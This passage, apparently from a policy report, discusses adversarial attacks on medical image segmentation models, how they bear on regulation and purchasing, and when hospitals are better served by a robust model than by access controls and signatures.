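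These results cover changes of scanner and do not show that the predictor would expose a deliberate attack. The perturbations in training were designed to lower the estimated score, but an attacker who knew about the predictor could look for one that ruins the contour and keeps the score high. A hospital should therefore treat the predictor only as protection against poor scans until someone has tested it by attacking it and the segmentation model together.

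Flagging need not take much time. Based on the contouring times in the head and neck study, contouring one patient in ten by hand would raise the average time per patient from 17 minutes to about 21.

### Testing again after every update

Manufacturers retrain their models, and a new version with the same Dice score on clean scans may respond differently to attack, as D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification suggests. Each new version therefore needs a new attack computed on its own weights. Reusing the old adversarial examples would be a transfer attack, and the new version could look robust simply because those examples were computed for the old weights.

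US manufacturers can agree updates with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the final guidance on these plans, which the agency issued in August 2025. A manufacturer could include a robustness limit in its plan, for example that Dice under a named attack may not fall by more than 0.05.

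The EU's transition rule could discourage manufacturers from replacing a fragile network with a more robust one. A device on sale before August 2028 stays outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, and the replacement might count as such a change.

### Buying a more robust model or securing the system

A less accurate but more robust model makes most sense when the buyer, such as an insurer or the sponsor of a drug trial, receives images from people who may profit from a wrong contour. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because the sender can alter an image before signing it. A robust model is also attractive when the weights are public, or when software acts on the contours without a clinician's review. Its advocates can also argue that the model's resistance remains even if someone misconfigures the access controls.

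A model that resists one attack may not resist another. SwinUNETR's large lead under PGD on BTCV mostly disappeared under VAFA. Lower accuracy on clean scans affects patients every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Choosing ROG over nnU-Net would nearly halve Dice for lung tumours, and no plausible rate of attack on an ordinary hospital would justify that loss.

The case for securing the system is therefore stronger when a hospital segments its own scans on its own network. Access controls and signatures can protect the scan, the finished contour and the patient's record, whereas a robust model does not stop an intruder from editing the contour or the record. These measures also apply to attacks that nobody thought to test, but staff must maintain them for as long as the model is in use, and they are weaker against insiders with legitimate access.

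Even imperfect controls can change which model is better. If errors under attack do ten times as much harm as ordinary ones, SwinUNETR is a better choice than SegResNet once attackers use PGD to alter more than 0.8% of scans. If they tried to alter 1%, controls that stopped a quarter of the attempts would reduce the share to 0.75%, making SegResNet the better choice.

Most hospitals should probably buy the more accurate model and work on securing it. The exception is when the models' scores on clean scans are too close to separate, as with the two brain MRI networks, because choosing the more robust model then gives up almost no accuracy. Regulators do not require a score under attack, so a buyer who wants one has to ask for it in the contract, which should specify the attack, its perturbation budget and the number of steps, and require a new result after each update.
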